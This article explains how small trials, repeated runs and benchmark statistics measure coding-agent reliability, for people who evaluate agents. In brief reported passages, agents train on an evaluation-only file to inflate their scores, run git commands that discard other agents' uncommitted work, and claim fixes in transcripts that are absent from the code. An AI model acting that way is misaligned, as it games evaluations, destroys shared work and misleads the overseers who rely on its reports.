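# What small test batches reveal about coding-agent failures at scale

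## What an evaluation of a coding agent samples

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by repeatedly reading files, running commands and editing code until it ends the job or reaches a limit. Developers usually try an agent on a test batch before they rely on it. Each task in the batch has starting files and a way to grade the result, and one complete attempt at a task is called a run. Public benchmarks hold a few dozen to a few hundred tasks, while a private trial before a large job may be much smaller. In its best-practice guide for the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic advises people with a large migration to refine their instructions on the first two or three files before running the full set, which has 2,000 files in the guide's example.

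How much a test batch reveals about later failures depends partly on its size and partly on which pieces of software it runs. For example, a team wants an agent to switch 10,000 files from an old programming library to a new one. The team tests the agent on 20 of them, one run per file, finds nothing wrong, and starts the full job.

### One run, step by step

Valente, a software engineering researcher, built Ark, a coding agent small enough to read in full, and describes it component by component in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026). Ark has 1,471 lines of Python, 18 of which form its central loop. A run begins with an empty memory. In each round, the program sends the model a fixed set of instructions, the task and the contents of the memory. It must resend all of this each time because the model retains nothing between calls. The model responds with a single action: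 list files, read a file, search for text, run the project's tests, or finish. The program carries out the action, appends the output to the memory and begins the next round. To finish, the model supplies a patch, which is a list of the lines to change. If the model has not finished after a maximum number of rounds, the program stops with an error.

Grading comes after the run, and for coding tasks it usually means running automated tests on the final code. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives agents real bug reports from Python projects, and a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed and breaks none of the others. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run, which is everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent can say in the transcript that it fixed the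 bug when the bug is still in the code. The tests check only the parts of the outcome that they execute.

A run is therefore only one of many paths the agent could have taken. On a second attempt at the same task, the model may open different files, run into different errors and produce a different patch, so an agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time.

### Two programs with untested paths

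The harness is the ordinary program around the model that calls it, runs the tools, keeps the history and handles errors. Anthropic's definition of agent evaluation covers the harness and the model together, so a score applies to the pair. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that developers update harnesses much more often than they retrain models, and that an update can change which tools are available, how the harness handles context or how the loop ends while the model stays the same.

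A harness has branches, where execution can continue in more than one way. Even Ark's short loop has several. When the model chooses to finish, a handler performs the final checks on the patch, and if the handler returns nothing, the loop continues to another round. The loop's last line handles runs that use up all their rounds. A batch in which every run finishes promptly with an acceptable patch executes neither path. Valente covers such lines with 50 unit tests that together execute every line of Ark's source code. Ark's benchmark result, eight of ten tasks solved, could not have shown that every line had been run. Production harnesses are far larger, and they add code for retries, timeouts and lost connections that a run without such problems doesn't execute.

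The code the agent writes is a second program with its own branches. Suppose one of the 10,000 files saves reports to disk and has a few lines that handle a full disk. The agent rewrites those lines but leaves in a call to a function that the new library lacks. Python doesn't raise an error for a missing function until it executes the call, so the file loads, the grading tests save a report to a disk with free space, and the run counts as a success. The fault stays in the team's code, where it can cause a failure long after the agent has finished.

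A fault in the harness disrupts the agent's own work while it runs, perhaps across many files at once, whereas a fault in the migrated code harms whoever uses that code later. More trial runs may well expose harness faults, but they do little to expose faults in the migrated code if every run uses the same grading tests, with the same gaps.

### What a clean trial rules out

Suppose a particular failure occurs in each run with probability *p*, independently of the other runs. Then it occurs in none of *n* runs with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and in at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

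In the migration trial, *n* is 20. The team has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of seeing a failure that affects 10% of files, but only a 2% chance of seeing one that affects 0.1%. The rarer failure is almost certain to appear in the full job of 10,000 files, where the expected number of failures is the number of files times the rate, or about ten. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies the same calculation to the safety failures of language models.

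| Failure | Chance of appearing in 20 runs | Chance of appearing in 300 runs | Expected number in 10,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affects 10% of files | 88% | over 99.9% | 1,000 |
| Affects 1% of files | 18% | 95% | 100 |
| Affects 0.1% of files | 2% | 26% | 10 |

The calculation also works backwards, from a clean trial to the failure rates that remain plausible. By convention, the highest plausible failure rate is the value of *p* at which *n* clean runs would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 50 clean runs, a failure rate of nearly 6% is still plausible. The approximation is slightly high for very small batches, giving 15% for 20 runs when the exact figure is 14%. The team's 20 clean runs are therefore compatible with about 1,400 bad files out of 10,000.

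Small batches are still useful. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, because changes early in an agent's development tend to have large effects, which a small sample can show. This is sound advice for a developer who wants to know whether yesterday's change helped, but not for a team that wants to know whether one file in a thousand will come out wrong. The team would need about 3,000 runs, close to a third of the whole job, to have a 95% chance of seeing such a failure even once. Some methods can forecast rare failures from fewer observations, but they need assumptions beyond a count of clean runs.

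The formula also assumes that the 20 files are a random draw from the 10,000. If the team picked the first 20 in the folder, or the 20 it understood best, the result describes files like those. Running the agent 20 times on one file can't replace running it once on each of 20 files, because runs on the same task share that task's peculiarities. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that more tasks reduce uncertainty about performance across tasks, while more runs reduce uncertainty from variation in execution, and that neither can replace the other.

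So far *p* has referred to one particular failure. A team about to start a large job also worries about failures that nobody has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next session with an agent contains a kind of failure absent from all the earlier ones. The problem resembles an old one in ecology, estimating how likely the next animal recorded is to belong to a new species. The paper's method computes an upper bound on this chance after every session, and the bound remains valid however often the developer checks it and whenever testing stops.

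The method was tested on about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions from public GitHub projects, whose failures had been sorted into 538 categories. Given correct failure labels, it needed an average of 3,045 sessions to put the chance of a new kind of failure below 10%. By the rule of three, 30 runs without one particular failure are enough to put the chance of that failure below 10%. The gap is so wide because there are many rare kinds of failure, and although each is unlikely, one or another of them keeps occurring.

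### Triggers that are missing from the trial

All of these figures rest on a further assumption, that *p* is the same in the trial and in the full job. For many software failures it is not. A branch runs only when some condition, its trigger, sends execution there, and the trigger may depend on circumstances that the trial lacks. It helps to split *p* in two:

*p* = *q* × *f*

Here *q* is the chance that the trigger occurs during a run, and *f* is the chance that the branch fails once execution reaches it.

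Suppose the model's provider limits the number of requests per minute, and the team's harness has a branch that should wait and resend a request when it exceeds this rate limit. Because of a programming error, the branch instead marks the file as done and moves on to the next. In the trial, a single agent works through the 20 files one after another and never comes near the limit, so *q* is zero. For the full job, the team starts a hundred agents at once, which is enough to exceed the limit at some point, so the faulty branch is certain to run.

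If 2% of the files in the full job meet the limit and the branch fails every time, *f* is 1, *p* is 2%, and the team loses 200 files. If a 2% failure rate had applied evenly across the trial and the job, a trial of 20 files would have had a 33% chance of catching the failure, and a trial of 200 files a 98% chance. The retry fault cannot appear in either trial while one agent works alone, so the probability of missing it is (1 − 0)^*n*, which is 1 for every *n*. A two-minute trial with a hundred agents would probably have been more informative than a week-long trial with one.

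Software testers have long used a finer version of this split. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020) describes the PIE framework (propagation, infection, execution), which estimates how likely a piece of code is to run, how likely it then is to corrupt the program's data, and how likely the corrupted data is to change the output. The first probability corresponds to *q*, and the other two together make up *f*. *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) adds a condition from later work, that a test must also check the part of the output that has changed. In the migration, a test can detect the fault only if the retry branch runs, the branch records an unfinished file as done, the unchanged file ends up in the final result, and the test checks that file. If the tests check only files whose content has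 changed, the fault can occur during the trial without being recorded. A clean trial can therefore mean that the trigger never occurred, that the branch happened to work, or that the grading missed a failure.

Li and colleagues' guarantee has the same limit. Their method allows the test sessions to differ from the later work, provided that the developer knows the difference and can bound it. If some situation makes up 2% of the real work but only 0.1% of the test, each new kind of failure found there counts twenty times. A situation that makes up 0% of the test would need an infinite weight, so the guarantee no longer holds. Jarmak writes that more runs "can narrow uncertainty around the wrong population", and that no sample-size formula makes up for important cases that the task set omits.

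Something close to the invented migration happened in 2026 to Bun, a program for running JavaScript. Its creator, Sumner, used Claude to translate the whole code base, more than half a million lines, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the trial covered three files and the full job 1,448. About two minutes into the full job, one agent ran a git command that sets aside all uncommitted changes, another ran the command that restores them, and then an agent ran one that discards them. These commands are routine for a programmer working alone, but the agents shared one copy of the code, so each command also affected the others' unfinished work. Sumner reports this collision only from the full run. It happened because several agents were working in the same folder, and a trial of three files gives little chance for that. Sumner changed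 the instructions to forbid such commands and later divided the work among four copies of the code, with 16 agents on each.

The small trial was still useful. In its own account of the migration, Anthropic (2026) says the three-file test caught two critical issues that would otherwise have spread across all 1,448 files. This is consistent with the probabilities, since a mistake that affects half of all files has an 88% chance of appearing in a random sample of three. The translated code then passed Bun's entire existing test suite of about a million assertions, but 19 regressions (things that had worked before and no longer did) surfaced after the switch to the new code. That is a small number for a million lines. The faults were in the second program, the code that the agents wrote, and the existing tests had either not reached them or not checked their effects.

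When a trigger is missing from the trial, evaluators can produce it on purpose. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) do this for one of the measurements in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They run a set of tasks normally, run it again with artificial timeouts and error responses from the tools, and divide the second success rate by the first. Such a test raises *q* and so gives information about *f*, but it cannot measure how often timeouts will occur in real work.

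To use an evaluation as a forecast, readers need to know how many tasks it contained, how many times the agent ran each one, and which paths through the harness and the finished code those runs executed. They also need to know what the evaluators predicted before wider use began, because later failures can confirm or refute only predictions that someone made beforehand.

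## SWE-bench Verified agents run ten times each

Most published scores for coding agents come from a single run per task. To find out how much such scores depend on luck, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They used three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding; and Devstral-2, a larger model built for coding. Each model ran in two harnesses, the researchers' own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and at two temperature settings. These twelve configurations produced 60,000 runs in total.

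### Ten scores for the same agent

Each configuration's best and worst scores across its ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent averaged 31.4% and ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%, while Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym averaged 23.9% and ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. The standard deviations, which measure how far a typical score lies from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

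This makes small improvements hard to interpret. Suppose a developer tests an agent once, rewrites its instructions, tests it again and sees the score rise by two points. Both scores contain error, so their difference is noisier than either one, with a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. Two tests of an unchanged agent would therefore differ by two points or more about a third of the time.

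### Variation at temperature 0

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature determines how often the program running the model picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature 0 the program always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same request always produces the same answer.

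Scores at temperature 0 varied at least as much as scores at the model developers' recommended settings. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% at temperature 0. The change also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average in nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%. A team that tested this model at temperature 0 for repeatability and then used it at the recommended setting would have tested a much weaker agent than the one it deployed.

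*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the problem mainly to server load. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chips divide up the sums. The token probabilities for one user's request therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the server. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one is more probable.

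The company sent a large Qwen3 model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

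Coding agents' results also vary because the agents read the output of the commands they run, which can depend on timing and on the machine. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), machine configuration alone can change a benchmark score by several percentage points.

Small differences between runs can grow because each token becomes part of the model's input for the next. Bjarnason and colleagues compared runs on the same task token by token and found that they usually diverged within the first few percent of tokens, often within the first 1%. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median divergence came at the 5th token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0.

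In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the agent had to add a method to a class that splits results into pages in Django, a Python web framework. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, then the model wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the agent searched a single file and inserted the method where it broke the program's syntax. In the second, it searched a whole directory, examined the code more carefully and found the right place.

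One pair of runs can't show that the choice of verb caused the failure. Early divergence also doesn't necessarily change the result, because Devstral-2's runs in nano-agent diverged early too, and all five runs still succeeded on about half the tasks.

### pass@k and pass^k

With ten runs per task, evaluators can tell apart the tasks that an agent always solves and those it solves only now and then. The average success rate, pass@1, mixes the two together. Two other measures separate them: pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent solved a task in *c* of *m* runs, the estimates for that task are

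pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The benchmark's figure is the average over all its tasks.

Suppose an agent solved a task in 7 of 10 runs. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs. Only one of these combinations contains all three failures, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 99.2%. All three runs are successes in 35 of them, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29.2%.

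| *k* | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 93.3% | 46.7% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | 100% | 8.3% |

The last row shows 100% because the agent failed only three times, so any five of its runs include at least one success. An agent with a true success rate of 70% would still fail five times in a row about once in 400 tries. Raising 70% to the fifth power gives an estimate of 16.8% for pass^5, twice the figure in the table. The counting formula is unbiased, but this shortcut is too high on average because overestimating the success rate raises the fifth power more than an equal underestimate lowers it.

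DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Some tasks were evidently much easier for it than others, because if it had had a 34.4% chance of solving every task on each run, it would have solved fewer than 1% of them in all five runs.

Subtracting pass^5 from pass@5 gives the share of tasks with mixed results, which the agent solved in some of five runs but not all. Here that share is 37.4%, or 187 of the 500 tasks. An agent's score can stay within a few points from run to run even when its results on more than a third of the tasks are a matter of chance, because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. If each of the 187 were a coin toss, the number solved would have a standard deviation of about seven tasks, or 1.4 points, close to the 1.5 that the researchers measured.

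Devstral-2 in nano-agent was steadier, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. The same model did far worse in R2E-Gym, where it averaged 35.4% at temperature 0. Allowing five attempts raised its R2E-Gym success rate by 24.9 points, the largest such gain in the experiment, but the result was still slightly below its single-attempt rate in nano-agent.

The right measure depends on how people will use the agent. For the team migrating 10,000 files, pass@1 is the right measure if the agent handles each file once. Pass@5 would apply only if the team ran the agent five times on every file and could recognise a correct result among the five. Someone who gives an agent the same job every night and needs it to work each time should look at pass^k.

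### Runs needed to detect a small gain

Averaging several runs reduces the noise, but slowly, since the standard deviation of an average of *n* runs is σ/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of a single run. To detect a gain half as large, a developer needs half as much noise, and that takes four times as many runs. For two agents whose true scores differ by Δ, the number of runs needed of each is

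*n* ≥ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / Δ²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Bjarnason and colleagues worked out the number of runs for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations in their data:

| Gain to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
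| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

At the median, detecting a one-point gain takes 36 runs of each agent on each of the 500 tasks, or 36,000 runs in all. The smallest numbers in the table are too low, because the formula treats σ as known and two runs give only a rough estimate of it. All the numbers apply only to gains on these 500 tasks.

### One task repeated 52 times

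A benchmark averages over many tasks, but a team often has just one job and may care how good the result is, not only whether it passes. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a working program that trains a model to predict whether an American flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and asked them to improve it. They scored each finished program on a million flights that the agents never saw. They used AUC, the chance that the model ranks a late flight above a punctual one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The original program scored 0.7148.

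One study paired three harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two open-weight models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash) and ran each pairing 52 times. Excluding runs that broke the task's rules, the six pairings' averages were within 0.0095 of each other. The standard deviation of a typical pairing's runs was 0.0107, so repeat runs of one pairing varied more than the averages of different pairings. When the researchers drew three runs from each of two pairings with the same model, the weaker pairing had the higher average in 28% to 44% of the draws. Reliably separating the best and worst harness would take about 113 runs of each on GLM-5.3 Flash, and about 39 on the larger GLM-5.3.

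Repeating runs was far more useful for getting one good program. Picking the best of three attempts that followed the rules, using data available to the agents, raised the median score by 0.0081. That is nearly as much as the average gain of 0.0091 from switching to GLM-5.3, which cost about fifteen times as much per run at list prices.

The long series of runs also revealed behaviour that a short one could easily have missed. The agent broke the rules on data use in ten of the 312 runs, and in five of those it trained on a file meant only for evaluation. The seven highest scores all came from those ten runs. Hermes with GLM-5.3 Flash trained on the evaluation file in 4 of its 52 runs. At that rate, the behaviour would have a 21% chance of appearing in a trial of three runs and a 55% chance in a trial of ten.

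### Stronger models of late 2026

The best configuration in the ten-run experiment solved less than two thirds of SWE-bench Verified, and agents have improved a good deal since then. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that the benchmark's leading agents all solve the same 285 tasks and fail the same 51. If those results held in every run, chance could affect only the other 164 tasks, and the standard deviation of a score could not exceed about 1.3 points.

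Repeated runs of newer models are available on other benchmarks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) analysed five runs per task on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which agents do command-line jobs. The share of tasks with mixed results was about as large as for the older models.

| Model | Benchmark | Tasks with mixed results in five runs |
|---|---|---|
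| DeepSWE-preview (R2E-Gym) | SWE-bench Verified | 37% |
| Devstral-2 (nano-agent) | SWE-bench Verified | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 42% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 42% |

The comparison is loose, because the two benchmarks contain different tasks and results vary most on tasks near the limit of an agent's ability. The Terminal-Bench runs also came from public leaderboard entries with their own harnesses and settings. Still, single runs of these models clearly remain unreliable. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks in its first run but failed 21 of them at least once across its five runs.

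GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were steadier than their predecessors here, but with only 66 tasks, the differences could be due to chance. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, Opus 5.5 was the less steady of the two Opus models. The measurements of instability are also noisy. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on 87 of that benchmark's tasks, and its results varied on 25% of them. In a second round on 50 of the same tasks, its results varied on 46%.

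Results on other 2026 benchmarks also vary between runs. On *SWE Atlas* (2026), which covers coding work beyond fixing reported bugs, pass@3 scores were two to three times as high as pass^3 scores. *EvoWeb* (2026), in which agents extend web applications over ten successive requests, does not rank its two leaders, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, against each other because the gap between them is within run-to-run variation.

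### Paths that repetition leaves untested

More runs measure how unstable an agent is on the chosen tasks, but they reach new code paths only by chance. In the ten-run experiment, an average run included about 31 tool calls, and R2E-Gym allowed at most 100. If the agent got lost in an extra run, it might reach that limit and trigger the code that handles it. But repetition can't reach a branch if the trial lacks the condition that triggers it, such as the rate limit in the migration example.

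Repeated runs cannot test a feature that the harness lacks. Both harnesses in the experiment kept the full history of each run, so none of the 60,000 runs tested what happens when a harness summarises or cuts a history that has grown too long, as many production harnesses do.

The flight-delay programs show the same limit. The agents tuned them on flights from 2006, and the unseen flights used for scoring were also from 2006. None of the 446 scored programs that followed the rules did worse than the original. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tried the same programs on flights from 2007, two thirds of the average gain disappeared and 33 of the programs did worse than the original. More runs scored on the 2006 flights would not have revealed these losses.

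## What Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks can show

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, such as repairing a git repository, setting up a web server's request log or modernising a COBOL program. Each leaderboard entry is one model in one harness, and most entries run every task five times, for 445 runs in all. Repeating the tasks averages out some of the random variation between attempts, but a different set of 89 tasks would still give different scores.

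### Five runs of the same task

*Terminal Bench 2.0* (GitHub user simonw, 2026) tabulates the results of 27 entries. The Droid harness with GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3%, and the Judy harness with Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.6%. Droid passed all five runs of the regex-chess task and Judy failed all five, while the results were reversed on qemu-alpine-ssh. When an agent gets the same result on every run of a task, as here, the runs after the first add almost no information.

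Droid's whole lead over Judy comes from five tasks on which its success rate was at least 80 percentage points higher. If the benchmark's designers had happened to leave those five out, the two agents would have tied. Yet Droid's five complete passes through the benchmark all scored between 76.4% and 78.7%. The repeated passes alone would make the score seem a far more precise measure of command-line skill than it is.

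Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a larger population. The standard error of a score, which measures how far it is likely to lie from the population average, then has two parts:

standard error = √((*V* + *W*/*k*) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of tasks and *k* the number of runs on each. *V* is the variance of the true success rates from task to task, and *W* is the average variance of single runs around their own task's rate. Adding runs reduces only *W*/*k*, while adding tasks reduces the contributions of both *V* and *W*/*k*.

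Suppose the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes *V* equal to 1/12 and *W* equal to 1/6. With 89 tasks and one run per task, the standard error is 5.3 points. Five runs per task reduce it to 3.6 points, and a hundred reduce it only to 3.1. An analyst who treated the 445 runs from the five-run case as independent would get 2.4 points, a third too small.

Treating runs as independent understates the error more when runs of the same task agree more. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the correlation between runs of one task is typically between 0.5 and 0.8. At those values, 445 runs provide about as much information as 106 to 148 independent runs, and correct error bars are about twice as wide as ones that assume independence.

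A simple way to get correct error bars is to resample whole tasks, as *ClawsBench* (2026) does for its tests of office assistants. For Terminal-Bench, a program would draw 89 tasks at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. It would include all five runs of a task each time it drew that task, so the runs wouldn't be treated as five separate tasks. It would then compute the average score, repeat the procedure 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library for calculations of this kind.

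Published margins may leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. On the newer Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 64.8%, with a margin of 3.1 points. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, the margin reflects variation between runs, so it describes how much the score would move if someone ran the same 66 tasks again. If it is a 95% interval, including the uncertainty from task choice would widen it to roughly 10 points.

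### Agents that the leaderboard cannot separate

Comparing two agents is easier than measuring one, provided that both do the same tasks. Subtracting their results task by task removes much of the difference in difficulty, since a task that is hard for one agent is usually hard for the other. Miller gives a formula for the smallest true gap that a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting:

smallest gap = 2.8 × √((*D* + *W*₁/*k* + *W*₂/*k*) / *n*)

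*D* is the variance, across tasks, of the difference between the two agents' true success rates, and *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the agents' run-to-run variances. If difficulty is evenly spread, as before, and the two agents' success rates have a correlation of 0.5, *D* is 1/12 and the formula gives these results:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Runs per agent | Smallest gap likely to be detected |
|---|---|---|---|
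| 89 | 1 | 89 | 19.2 points |
| 89 | 5 | 445 | 11.5 points |
| 89 | 100 | 8,900 | 8.7 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 9.0 points |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 5.4 points |

Running 400 tasks once each is therefore more informative than running 89 tasks five times each, and it takes slightly fewer runs. Real data give similar numbers. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming in a game engine, ran 13 models 16 times on each of 84 tasks, and the smallest detectable gap for the median pair of models was still 9.2 points. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper on the ROME model, raises the same problem with Terminal-Bench and presents a 400-task alternative, Terminal Bench Pro.

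One reanalysis of the public results for Terminal-Bench 2.0 compared 26 entries by resampling whole tasks. It found no significant difference in 24 of the 25 pairs of adjacent entries on the leaderboard. The entries in places 5 to 13 were especially close, with scores between 62% and 67%. Still, the 89 tasks were enough to show a significant difference in 77% of all 325 possible pairs.

The small number of tasks only partly explains why closely ranked agents are hard to separate. Dong et al. (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that the top ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 form a single statistical tier, meaning that none can be separated from the leader. The same is true of the top ten on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. In September 2024, the top ten there spanned 19.2 points and three tiers. They now span only 3.6 points, less than the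 gap of about 6.3 points that Dong et al.'s test can detect on that benchmark. The paper recommends publishing tiers instead of ranks.

Failing to detect a difference between two agents does not prove that they are equally good. Under the table's assumptions, a comparison on 89 tasks with five runs each would miss a true gap of 5 points about 77% of the time. If the same gap held in a migration of 10,000 files, it would amount to 500 files. To show that two agents are practically equivalent, a team must first decide how large a gap would matter, then show that the whole error interval lies within that limit. A measured gap of 1 point with a margin of error of 8 points is compatible with either agent being clearly better.

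### Rankings from fewer tasks

Many decisions require only a ranking, which may take fewer than 89 tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) studied eight benchmarks covering coding, web browsing and customer service, with results from 33 harnesses. Running fewer tasks could save a lot of money, since the median run on just 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks cost $163.

Ndzomga used some agents' results to choose a subset of tasks, then tried to predict other agents' results on the full benchmark from the subset alone. In some tests, the agents being predicted used a harness that none of the first group used, or had joined the leaderboard later. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.90 to 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Choosing the best method afterwards inflates these figures somewhat, but the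 average over all methods was still 0.85 to 0.91.

Predictions of the scores themselves were much less reliable. Ndzomga measured them with

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average score)

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average score. With the best methods, it ranged from 0.90, when one agent at a time was hidden, down to 0.54, when a random fifth of the agents were.

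A change that raises or stretches all the scores together preserves their ranking but can make predictions of the scores wrong, so rank correlation can be perfect even when *R*² is negative. Suppose three agents solve 30%, 45% and 60% of a subset, and earlier results suggest that such agents will score 50%, 58% and 66% on the full benchmark. But these agents use a new harness that works better on the tasks outside the subset, and they actually score 60%, 65% and 70%. The predicted order is correct, so the rank correlation is 1, but the predictions are too low by 10, 7 and 4 points, which makes *R*² equal to −2.3.

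Errors in the tasks can have the same effect. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. After repairs, scores across 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the agents' ranking changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the old and new results.

Ndzomga recommends keeping only tasks that between 30% and 70% of past attempts have solved. If an agent solves a task with probability *p*, the information that one run gives about its ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). That product is 0.25 for a task with even odds but less than 0.05 for one that agents solve 95% of the time. A task that every agent passes, or every agent fails, cannot affect the agents' ranking.

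On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the rule kept 39 tasks and gave an average rank correlation of 0.98. Random sets of the same size did equally well on average, and even the worst had a correlation of 0.96. The rule was more useful on CoreBench Hard, where about 14 selected tasks gave 0.90 and random sets averaged 0.78. It failed on SciCode, which had only four tasks in the required range. The rule also requires results from at least five to ten agents on the full benchmark, and a large jump in agents' ability can make the selection obsolete.

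This is good evidence that small sets can rank agents of widely varying ability, but weaker evidence that they can rank the leaders. The Terminal-Bench data covered 101 agents, many with widely separated scores, and a rank correlation can be high overall even when the order of agents with similar scores is mostly chance. The subset's tasks also count towards the full score that the subset is supposed to predict. The full score itself comes from only 89 tasks, so a subset that matched its ranking perfectly would also reproduce any errors in it due to chance.

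### Eight tasks for comparing two versions

In *DeltaSelect*, Conn (2026) looks for tasks that help developers tell whether a change has improved their agent, even when each task is run only once. Conn used DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks, with four runs per task for each of 50 combinations of model and reasoning level. For each task, Conn drew one run per combination and calculated the correlation between these single results and the combinations' full scores. Conn repeated this 10,000 times and recorded the correlation that 95% of the draws exceeded.

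Only 22 of the 113 tasks reached a correlation of 0.50 on this measure when agents were given partial credit, which is the fraction of tests for the new behaviour that their code passed. With pass-or-fail scoring, 11 tasks reached it.

Conn then used eight of the tasks to revise the instructions given to GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, in the Codex harness. The thirteen evaluations cost $27.86 altogether. The final version cost 58% less to run than the initial one and was cheaper on all eight tasks. If the change had no consistent effect on cost, all eight differences would point the same way only 0.8% of the time (2 in 256), so eight tasks were enough to establish the saving. They were not enough to establish an improvement in the score, which rose from 36.5% to 42.4%. That gain could easily have been luck, since repeats of unchanged versions differed by up to 4.3 points.

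Scores from one harness did not carry over to another. Using published runs from another harness, Conn's method predicted that the unmodified model would score about −0.5% at low reasoning (its linear formula can go below zero). In Codex the model scored 20.4%. Conn therefore advises developers to measure their starting point in the harness they will use, and warns against treating the method as a ranking or a safety evaluation. Conn also did not compare the chosen tasks with random ones at equal cost, so it is unproven that selecting tasks works better than picking them at random.

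### Rare failures on easy tasks

The 30–70% rule discards the tasks that agents almost always solve. These tasks are nearly useless for ranking agents, but a rare failure would be easiest to recognise in them. In the results that simonw tabulated, agents passed git-leak-recovery in 121 of 123 runs. For a team that relies on an agent for similar work, the two failures may be the most important results in the set, because a failure rate of 1.6% would mean about 160 failures in 10,000 jobs.

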